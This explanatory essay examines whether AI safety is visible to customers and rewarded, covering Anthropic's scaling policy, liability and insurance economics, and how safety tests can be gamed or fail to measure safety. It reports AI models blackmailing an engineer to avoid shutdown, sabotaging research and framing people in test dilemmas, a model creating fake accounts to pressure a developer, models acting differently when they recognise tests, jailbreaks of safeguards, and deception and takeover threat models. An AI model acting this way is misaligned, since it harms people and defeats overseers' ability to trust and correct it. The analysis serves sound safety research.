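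Even an act that costs every company the same can reveal what a company values. Suppose a delay costs any developer $120 million, and a careful developer values the added safety itself at $50 million. If being seen as careful earns a developer another $100 million, the careful developer delays and the careless one doesn't. If it earns $150 million, both delay, and customers can no longer use a delay to tell them apart. So the better safety sells, the weaker a sacrifice is as evidence that a company cares about safety. Amodei should welcome that outcome, because a race to the top depends on careless companies copying careful ones. But the public gains nothing if the careless developer waits four months and releases the same model.

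Amodei conceded that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his nine decisions. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of them was a scheme, but suspects that in several cases Anthropic had little choice for other legitimate reasons.

### Calvin's list and the promise to pause

Calvin's own list had nine items. Four concerned Anthropic's growth: a team designing its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude's role in leading 26% of AI development tasks. Two concerned weaker safety policies. The list also included a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, that played down the break-ins by Claude models, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The last item was the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government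 to block a dangerous model. 凤凰网 reports that Calvin thinks Anthropic's staff would have condemned the same record if it had been OpenAI's.

Amodei answered that the first four items were ordinary business and came before his call for the industry to slow down. He defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better, and took responsibility for them. In his view, much of what Calvin criticised follows from a strategy that requires Anthropic to be at the frontier. That fits his theory, but a company that only wanted to win would also buy chips and computing power, so outsiders can't judge Anthropic's motives from those purchases.

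The bill is harder to fit into the strategy, since Amodei takes credit in his list for helping to pass state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said any override of state law should be narrow and the company would revise the wording. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the proposed federal standard was too weak to justify overriding the states at all.

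The most important policy change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

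Anthropic's promise to pause came closer to meeting Spence's condition than anything else it had offered, because a developer with good safeguards could keep the promise and carry on working, while one with poor safeguards would have to stop. Williams and Freund think an actual pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously. But the promise was weaker than it looked, because the old policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was moving ahead without similar ones. Karnofsky expects that a company with little interest in safety would make such a promise to look good and abandon it once it became inconvenient, in which case the company would lose almost nothing by making it.

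Anthropic's safety policy had also become too demanding for a careful company. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next danger thresholds within two years. The policy would then have required protection against state-backed attackers, and he saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed the thresholds, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. He believes that some companies close behind would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than an example to follow.

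Karnofsky credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, because many teams had to cooperate on a goal the company had publicly declared. Anthropic says the protections came at a reasonable cost, and it has kept them.

Version 3.4 also keeps some promises that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and it's clear that no rival will have one soon, Anthropic will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. If any competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match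 it, but won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund think this last promise supports a race to the top, but they also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's retreat as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

### A belief that helps the business

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, has a different explanation of how safety helps Anthropic. He argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it feel justified in pursuing its business interests aggressively and even challenging the US government. Developers of leading models have lost tens of billions of dollars, partly because cheaper competitors soon copy what they build, so Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to release its best models and win users directly. Thompson therefore finds its conduct understandable, but he considers its way of justifying that conduct unique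 and says it gives "the cynics their fuel and Anthropic its magic".

If Thompson is right, safety could help Anthropic grow even if its customers cared only about ability and price. People who believe the world is safer with their company in the lead have a reason to work and compete hard, and they can defend almost any step that keeps it there. The company's success would then be poor evidence that customers reward safety.

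Amodei doesn't rely on the market alone. In November 2026 he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and limit how fast those companies let AI improve itself. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily, and he said its further steps demonstrated the principles he wants Congress to impose on everyone.

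## The case that visibility is not enough because others bear the harm

One argument for laws like the ones Amodei proposes would hold even if customers could see exactly how safe each model is. The worst harms would fall mostly on other people, so customers would still pay for too little protection against those harms.

A safety programme that cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5% prevents $25 billion of damage on average, so society should want it at any price below that. The table shows what the programme is worth to different people if everyone knows exactly what it does and cares only about their own losses.

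| Who | Loss in the disaster | Value of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | $5 trillion | $25 billion |
| The developer, which is worth $1 trillion | At most $1 trillion | At most $5 billion |
| A business customer with $1 billion at stake | $1 billion | $5 million |
| An average person | About $625 | About $3 |

If the programme costs $10 billion, the developer loses money by running it. Even if a billion subscribers each paid $3 extra, the developer would still be $2 billion short. Few would pay the extra, because a subscriber who switches to a cheaper rival gets the same protection as long as the others stay.

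The example counts only money, and a disaster that killed people would be much worse. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones of how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI wipes out humanity. Even if people give no weight to future generations, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in some versions, and Jones's main estimate is above 8%. If future generations count, they have the most at stake, but they can't buy safer AI.

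### A company can't lose more than it owns

Economists call the limit on the developer's losses the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible court bill of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, when it would have chosen another kind of plant if it had to pay for all the damage. It might also spend too little on making the plant safe.

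In Shavell's model, x is the cost of precautions and p(x) is the chance of an accident that remains after taking them. If an accident would do harm H, society is best off with the value of x that minimises

x + p(x) × H

A company that has assets A and is neutral about risk instead minimises

x + p(x) × A

When A is smaller than H, the company stops taking precautions too early. If A is small enough, it takes none.

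The policy writer Dean Ball applied this reasoning to AI, arguing that a company worth $800 billion has little incentive to prevent a $5 trillion cyberattack, since a much smaller disaster would ruin it. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) tries to quantify this incentive by assuming that the company would fail once claims reached $400 billion and that the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. The company's expected loss is then $40 million and society's is $500 million.

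The company therefore bears 8% of the expected harm, but it would choose to spend $13.3 million on safety, which is 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. The share is higher than 8% because Baker assumes that the first precautions do the most good, with figures that imply each $20 million of spending cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. The smaller sum leaves a risk of about 1 in 46,000, compared with 1 in 575,000 for the larger one. So a company can have a fairly large safety budget and still leave the public with more than 12 times as much risk as it should.

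The legal rule also affects how much a company spends. Under strict liability, it must pay for harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it was careless. The developer in the first example faces an average loss of $10 billion if it skips the programme. Under strict liability, the programme halves that loss, so it is worth $5 billion. Under a negligence rule, if courts treated the programme as the minimum of reasonable care, running it would remove the liability altogether and be worth $10 billion. Shavell concludes that the judgment-proof problem is less severe under negligence. But a court can apply that rule properly only if it knows which precautions were reasonable, which may be hard even for experts to judge with the most capable AI models.

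AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) argues that executives can't be relied on to prevent a global disaster just because they would suffer in it along with everyone else. An executive's own share of the danger can be small compared with the rewards of building a dangerous system, and an executive who expects a rival to build the same system may think that stopping would prevent very little.

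### Safety research helps rivals too

A developer also has to share the benefits of much of its safety research. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) points out that one company can use a tool for aligning AI without stopping another from using it, and that rivals may easily copy the tool once it is released. Economists call something with both properties a public good, and companies usually produce too little of it.

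Suppose the 1% risk in the first example comes equally from five developers, each worth $1 trillion. One of them discovers how to halve the risk from its models. If it keeps the method to itself, it gains $1 billion and society gains $5 billion. If it publishes the method and the other four adopt it, society gains $25 billion, but the inventor still gains only $1 billion. Each rival would be willing to pay up to $1 billion for the method, but not if it can copy the method for free. If the method cost $3 billion to discover, it would be worth far more to society than it cost, but the developer that paid for it would lose money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) adds that developers must pay much of the cost of safety research up front.

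Rivals copy capability research as well, so copying alone doesn't explain why a developer would favour capability over safety. But a developer can sell a more capable model until the others catch up, and it has nothing comparable to sell after making strangers safer. It still benefits when its rivals become safer. Trout expects an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, to damage the whole industry's reputation. That gives a developer some reason to publish its safety methods, especially if it worries about careless competitors.

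### The safety that customers would pay for anyway

These arguments are much weaker for safety that customers want for themselves. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak its files, whether or not anyone else benefits. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, similarly distinguishes accidents with a company's products from other accidents. Customers and competition already discourage the first kind, so Trout sees more need for outside pressure on the second, particularly where the harm could be catastrophic.

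The distinction matters to anyone deciding which safety research to support. A developer that cares only about profit will spend on safety until another dollar would earn more on capability. If it reaches that point after spending $100 million on preventing prompt injection, and a charity then pays for $10 million of the same work, the developer can cut its spending to $90 million and be just as well protected. The charity has in effect given the developer $10 million, some of which may go to capability. On this view, donors and researchers do more good by choosing work that no customer would fund, which could include research on controlling far more capable models, ways to check that countries are obeying an AI treaty, or campaigns for regulation.

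In practice the charity's money would rarely replace the developer's so exactly. A charity might fund a method years before any company sees a use for it, and publishing the method helps small developers that would never have paid for it. Researchers who want to prevent a catastrophe may also do the same job better than people whose task is to improve a score. Some work, such as defending agents against prompt injection, protects both customers and outsiders. Developers also pay for some safety that only outsiders need, as Anthropic does with its filters against biological weapons, which lose it sales.

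Safety spending also responds to accidents. The break-ins of July 2026 gave developers a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety and security, and governments a reason to look more closely. If accidents drive budgets, preventing small ones could make people relax, and total effort on safety might end up no higher. The argument also implies that preventing small accidents can do harm by removing warnings of larger ones. But a warning is useful only if people respond to it sensibly and the accident stays small, neither of which is guaranteed.

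### Making developers pay for the risk

If developers take too many risks because other people bear the harm, the textbook remedy is to make developers pay for it. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes doing this mainly through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. It calls for strict liability for developers and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

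Ordinary compensation can't cover a catastrophe, because the developer would be bankrupt and the courts might not be working. Weil would make developers pay for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial tricks and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants, so the ordinary damages are $10 million. The court also finds that using such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It adds the expected cost, $2 billion, as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant.

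American law would have to change first, because courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Courts are also reluctant to make punitive damages many times larger than the compensation, and in the example they are 200 times larger.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to arrive at the 0.2%. A jury that chose 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that chose 2% would award $20 billion. Weil admits the difficulty is formidable, but replies that any programme to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least gets to see how the system failed. This reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require a cheap and sensible precaution without deciding whether the risk is 0.02% or 2%, but punitive damages rise in proportion to the estimate.

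Weil's plan also requires small accidents to happen before large ones. If a launch with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe leads to this kind of lawsuit only one time in ten, the developer pays an average of $200 million, not $2 billion. Weil has conceded that liability could push companies to eliminate the small accidents without doing much to prevent the catastrophe. To avoid this, Weil would allow punitive damages only where the cheapest ways to reduce the smaller harm further would also reduce the larger risk. Courts would have to decide when that is true, which is another difficult technical question.

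State legislators have tried a more modest approach. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would make developers liable for some injuries "regardless of the degree of care they exercised". It doesn't include punitive damages for near misses or require insurance. It applies only if the AI system's conduct would be negligent or otherwise wrongful for a human adult, and if the user neither intended that conduct nor negligently caused it. A terrorist's victims therefore couldn't use it to sue the developer whose model helped make the weapon. In 2025, Weil supported a similar bill, which a state Senate committee set aside for further study.

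TechNet (2026), a trade association for technology companies, opposed the new bill, arguing that companies have no incentive to invest in safety if they are liable however careful they are. Shavell's model implies the opposite for any company with enough assets at stake, because precautions make an expensive accident less likely. TechNet also objects that companies would find the liability hard to predict or insure against, which is a stronger argument.

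Friedman suggests making the other frontier developers pay whatever the one responsible for a disaster can't. Five developers worth $1 trillion each could barely cover a $5 trillion disaster, and doing so would ruin them all. They would therefore have good reason to monitor one another and share safety methods. Each developer's share would depend on its risk, which Friedman would estimate from measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. But if a developer halved its risk with better safeguards, none of those three measures would fall, so its share would stay the same.

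### Courts, insurers and regulators need measurements too

Compulsory insurance shows most clearly why safety still has to be visible to somebody. Fairly priced insurance against the whole $5 trillion loss would cost $50 billion without the safety programme and $25 billion with it. A developer that had to buy this insurance would save $25 billion by running the programme, which is what the programme is worth to society.

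The developer gets this saving only if the insurer can tell that the programme works. Otherwise the insurer charges the same premium either way, and the fully insured developer gains nothing from the programme. An uninsured developer would at least gain $5 billion. In Shavell's model, therefore, compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care when insurers can observe it, and to no care at all when they can't. No insurer could pay out $5 trillion, but smaller policies have the same problem.

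Insurers usually estimate risk from past losses, and they have few to go on for AI catastrophes. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government copy an exercise it runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers have to work out what it would cost them. The losses in one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, came to more than $240 billion. An AI version could improve estimates of how much a disaster would cost. But because the exercise assumes the disaster happens, insurers couldn't use it to find out whether a developer had reduced the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%.

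Regulators can manage with rougher numbers. They can require precautions before a company releases a model, so it doesn't matter how much the company could pay after a disaster. But they need to know which precautions work, and Weil argues that no set of rules short of a ban could yet guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable models. If a developer demonstrated a better safeguard, regulators could require its rivals to use it, even if no customer would pay extra for it.

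## The case that visible safety measures mislead

Once insurers, regulators or customers reward developers for a good safety score, developers have a reason to raise the score whether or not the model gets safer. Some critics think a clear score could do more harm than no score, because people who trust it may stop looking for danger.

Economists call the problem Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

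Suppose 1,000 kinds of situation might tempt a model to misbehave, and it misbehaves in 200 of them. A test covers 50 of the 1,000, chosen at random. The model fails about ten, so the test gives an accurate failure rate of about 20%. To improve the result, the developer can train the model on the ten situations it failed, or pay for broader training that halves misbehaviour everywhere.

| What the developer does | Cost | Failures on the test (of 50) | Failures overall (of 1,000) |
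|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 10 | 200 |
| Trains on the ten failures | $1 million | 0 | 190 |
| Trains more broadly | $5 million | 5 | 100 |

A developer that cares only about its score will choose the $1 million option. If a rival chooses the broader training, customers will see five failures from the rival's model and none from the developer's, and they will prefer the developer's model even though it misbehaves almost twice as often. Similarly, one well-known trust seal turned out to be more common on untrustworthy websites. The safety score was accurate while nobody was trying to raise it, but it became misleading because the developer found a way to raise it that cost less than making the model safer.

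In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an engineer neglects safety work because the company can't measure it. In the case described here, the company measures safety, but the money still goes to the wrong work. A safety score can also rise just because a model has become more capable. Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents such a gain as safety progress.

### Training for the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which something similar happened. Models from several companies were already known to behave very badly at times in invented dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. The experiments used three such tests, which gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average.

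The researchers generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted the temptation. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts by telling the AI to care about things like honesty and established rules, and deleted those instructions before training. The AI had often ignored the bad option in the earlier transcripts, but in the new ones it was more likely to explain why that option was wrong. Training on the new transcripts reduced misbehaviour much more.

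The researchers also tried a quite different kind of training, in which a person faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. In one transcript, a security specialist asks whether automated defences should be free to disrupt more of a power grid without human approval. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens of training text | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
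|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, where the AI also explains why | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two models are equally safe by these tests, but they differed in Anthropic's automated audit, which covered a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best.

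Anthropic had already sold a model with this weakness. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas similar to the tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations unlike its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A customer who looked up only the blackmail result would have thought Anthropic had solved the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. They still think it is sensible for a narrow fault, such as a particular jailbreak, where the test covers most of what can go wrong.

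The researchers suspect that advice works because the model learns reasons it can apply elsewhere. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote the answers, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't written to resemble the test. The researchers admit they don't fully understand why some of these methods work, and they ran most of the experiments on smaller or older models.

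The results are partly encouraging. In the invented example, the developer trains for the test because that is cheaper. At Anthropic, the broader training was cheaper because it reached the same score with about a twenty-eighth as much text. A developer that knew this would choose the better method even if it cared only about the score. But somebody had to discover the method first, and Anthropic's researchers began by training for the test, the obvious approach.

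### Warnings that also advertise

The blackmail test was also meant for policymakers. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to give them results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Some critics think that companies publicise danger to sell their products. When a developer warns that its model can break into computer systems, a bank learns that the model is very good with software, and investors learn that it may be worth a lot of money. Neither learns much about how well the developer has protected anyone, so even a sincere warning may attract more investment in capability than in safety.

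OpenAI faced this accusation in 2019 over GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing news stories. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which Dario Amodei co-wrote while at OpenAI, said the company would release only a much smaller version for the time being, because people might use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wasn't sure it was right. It released larger versions in stages over the following months. According to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), some researchers saw the original decision as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

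In *OpenAI's GPT-2*, Lowe (2019) explained why people suspected a stunt. OpenAI had given journalists access to the model, frightening stories would get more coverage, and a non-profit could turn the attention into donations. Lowe, a former intern at OpenAI, believed the researchers were sincere but conceded that outsiders had to take their word for it. OpenAI also had little to lose, since it wasn't yet selling a text-writing model.

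When OpenAI released the full model that November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat. A sceptic could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated, and a supporter could answer that the delay had given people time to prepare. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February.

Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same accusation against Anthropic over the limited release of Mythos. He called the release "fear-based marketing" (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*) and compared Anthropic to a company that builds a bomb and then charges $100 million for a shelter. Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, accepted that some of the safety concerns were real.

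Digital Today reports that the *Financial Times* counted words related to risk, regulation and safety in official statements, social media posts and articles from the first part of 2026. Anthropic and Amodei used such words about 5 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Anthropic used "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times, while OpenAI used them 30 and 10 times.

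These figures are a poor guide to motives. A company that feared its own models would talk about risk just as often as one that wanted to impress customers. "Vulnerability" is also the normal word for a security flaw in software, and Anthropic was launching a model that finds such flaws. It is equally possible that OpenAI talks about danger too little.

Thompson sympathises with the cynics. He asks why Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, only two months after calling Mythos too dangerous for the public. But he also found Fable very impressive and can believe that the caution was justified. Masnick (2026), writing for the technology site Techdirt, heard from people in the industry that Mythos was useful but not magical. He thinks the truth probably lies between hype and appropriate caution.

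A company can also cite safety to justify a step that helps its business. Anthropic planned to secretly make Fable less helpful to people developing advanced language models, saying it didn't want to speed up rivals who might have weaker safeguards. After objections, it decided that Fable would instead pass those requests to an older model and tell the user. Thompson doesn't blame Anthropic for refusing to help its competitors. But a customer can't tell from the stated reason how much of the decision was about safety.

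### What the warnings cost

When the US government cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, some critics thought Anthropic's own statements were to blame. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei of fearmongering and said he had brought the restriction on himself. But LeCun also opposed the restriction, and *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he compared it to banning the printing press.

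Officials gave a different explanation. A senior official quoted in Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed Anthropic's response to concerns about Fable 5. David Sacks, who had overseen the government's AI policy, said that trusted partners had reported ways around the safeguards and that Anthropic had played them down. Both objected to how Anthropic handled the flaw, though years of warnings may have made officials more nervous about a small one.

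Anthropic's defenders can argue that its reputation for warnings has hurt its business. A government restriction made its two newest models unavailable for nearly three weeks and was lifted after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Anthropic's valuation depends on selling its most advanced models worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026). However, the loss doesn't prove that the warnings were sincere, because advertising can backfire too. Amodei's later call for slower development and stricter laws is stronger evidence, because he made it after seeing what the government could do.

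People who warn about AI also face organised opposition. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted attacks on them to keep AI unregulated, and that these attacks have influenced the White House. Johnston agrees that the groups spreading warnings are well funded and also deserve scrutiny.

The other defence is that silence would be worse. If a developer discovered that its model could break into hospitals' computers and told nobody, the hospitals wouldn't know to prepare for it. Lowe made a similar argument about GPT-2, asking whether researchers should wait for someone to misuse their work before deciding how to handle it. Lowe thought the problem OpenAI had raised was worth taking seriously even if the company wanted only publicity. This is a good reason to disclose danger, though it doesn't justify exaggeration.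 A developer can make exaggeration easier to spot by publishing enough detail for outsiders to check its claims.

### Tests that are harder to game

Developers can keep some tests out of training. Anthropic did this with its automated audit, which is how Kutasov and colleagues discovered that some very good scores on the blackmail tests meant little.

But a held-out test becomes less reliable if a developer keeps using it to choose between models. Suppose ten versions of a model all misbehave in 20% of situations, and the developer releases the one that does best on a held-out test of 50 situations. A typical version will fail in ten of them, but the best version will fail in only about six, purely by luck. The developer can then report a failure rate of 12% for a model that is no safer than the other nine. Kutasov and colleagues compared many sets of training data on the blackmail tests,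 so their best results may look slightly better than they should for the same reason.

Changing the tests also helps because models learn from the internet and may have read about a published test. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by using models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios. New scenarios can also show whether good behaviour depends on a small detail. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

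The disadvantage is that scores from different tests aren't comparable. If misbehaviour falls from 15% on last year's test to 10% on this year's, the model may be safer or the test easier. The developer can find out which by running the old model on the new test, but customers will know only if the developer publishes both results. New scenarios also won't help if a model recognises tests in general, as Claude Opus 5.5 apparently did in more than a third of its audit transcripts.

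Outside testers are useful because they can keep their methods secret from the developer and have less stake in a good result. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes how the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards, or attacking them to find weaknesses. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Yet the government's order followed a report of a narrower jailbreak, which Masnick traces to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The testers may have been right that no easy universal method existed, but they couldn't try everything that users would.

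Other outsiders check the documents instead of the model. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that system card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google on how open they were and how much a reader could verify. Such a review can catch a developer that leaves out an embarrassing test, but only if the reviewers know the test exists.

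Even tests run in good faith cover only the dangers somebody has thought of. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing, but Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which it would choose to do something catastrophic.

Scores are more trustworthy when nobody gains from a good one. Anthropic found the fault in its Claude 4 models through tests it ran during training, when failures helped researchers see what to fix. If a failure meant a fine or a lost contract, the company would have a reason to write easier tests.

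## Can safety progress be measured separately from capability?

Even a developer with no wish to make its model look good would find safety harder to measure than capability. This is partly because safety tests are used to find failures, the most important of which may be extremely rare, while capability benchmarks count successes, which are common.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model completes 350 of 500 tasks, a score of 70%. On a different 500 tasks of the same kind, luck alone would move the score a little. Statisticians measure that movement by the standard error, which for a success rate p and n tasks is

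√(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.02

A score lands within two standard errors of the model's true success rate about 95% of the time, so the true rate is probably between 66% and 74%. If next year's model scores 80%, the gain is almost certainly real.

Now suppose the developer wants to show that its model leaks confidential files less than once in a million tasks. If the model fails with probability p on each task, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is

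(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the developer must run n tasks, where n is large enough that a model with that rate would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a leak. This happens when pn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3, so n must be about 3/p. For a rate of one in a million, the model must complete about three million tasks without a leak. If it leaks once, the developer needs about 4.7 million tasks.

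One leak per million tasks isn't an especially strict standard, since a model that handles ten million tasks a day would still leak ten times a day. But at the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis reported for Claude Fable 5.2, running three million tasks would cost about $80 million. Showing an improvement takes even more tasks. If the old model fails twice in a million tasks and the new one fails once, the developer would have to run each model on about 12 million tasks to have even a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

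These calculations assume that the trials are like a random sample of real use, but attackers don't choose their prompts at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. By the same equation, an attacker whose software sends three million random prompts has a 95% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse or publish that prompt, and it may work every time. To measure safety against attackers, it is more useful to know how much time and money a successful attack takes than how often a random prompt succeeds.

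Good safety results in familiar situations may not carry over to new ones. An office assistant that has only drafted emails may get permission to make payments next month, and millions of clean email trials are little evidence that it will handle payments safely. Running the same 50 scenarios a million times measures a model's behaviour in those scenarios precisely, but it can't detect a fault that appears only in a 51st.

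### Four difficulties from 2022

Holden Karnofsky wished AI safety research worked like car safety research, where a company crashes a test car and learns roughly what would happen on the road. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he gave four reasons why it might not.

The Lance Armstrong problem is named after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years while running a sophisticated doping operation. If a new training method makes an AI system appear less deceptive, it may have made the system honest or better at hiding deception. In the King Lear problem, an AI system might behave well only as long as people can switch it off, just as Lear's daughters flattered him until he gave up the throne. Nobody can safely test that by giving the system a real chance to take over.

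Karnofsky's "lab mice" problem was that the AI systems of 2022 were too weak to deceive their supervisors in the way he feared, so studying them was like testing human medicine on mice. His "first contact" problem was that systems far beyond human ability might think in ways nobody can prepare for.

The lab mice problem has shrunk the most. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a real software developer during a test, so researchers can now study manipulation in the models that companies actually use. The Lance Armstrong problem has partly appeared, because models often recognise tests and sometimes act differently as a result. The other two problems are still mostly predictions. No AI system has had a clear opportunity to take control from people, and it would be dangerous to rely on such an event for evidence.

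### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

A safety test can also be precise and honestly run but measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything that ordinary capability benchmarks don't.

The researchers started with a table of scores that had a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Because the benchmarks used different scales, they adjusted every column to have the same average and spread.

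They then used principal component analysis to reduce the 12 columns to a single capability score for each model. The score, known as the first principal component, is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. It captured about 71% of the variation in the table, because models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

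Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose two rankings of five models are identical except that the top two models are swapped and so are the bottom two. Four of the differences are 1, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%.

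The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability at that level looks like another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
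| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attack prompts written by people | −31.4% |
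| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

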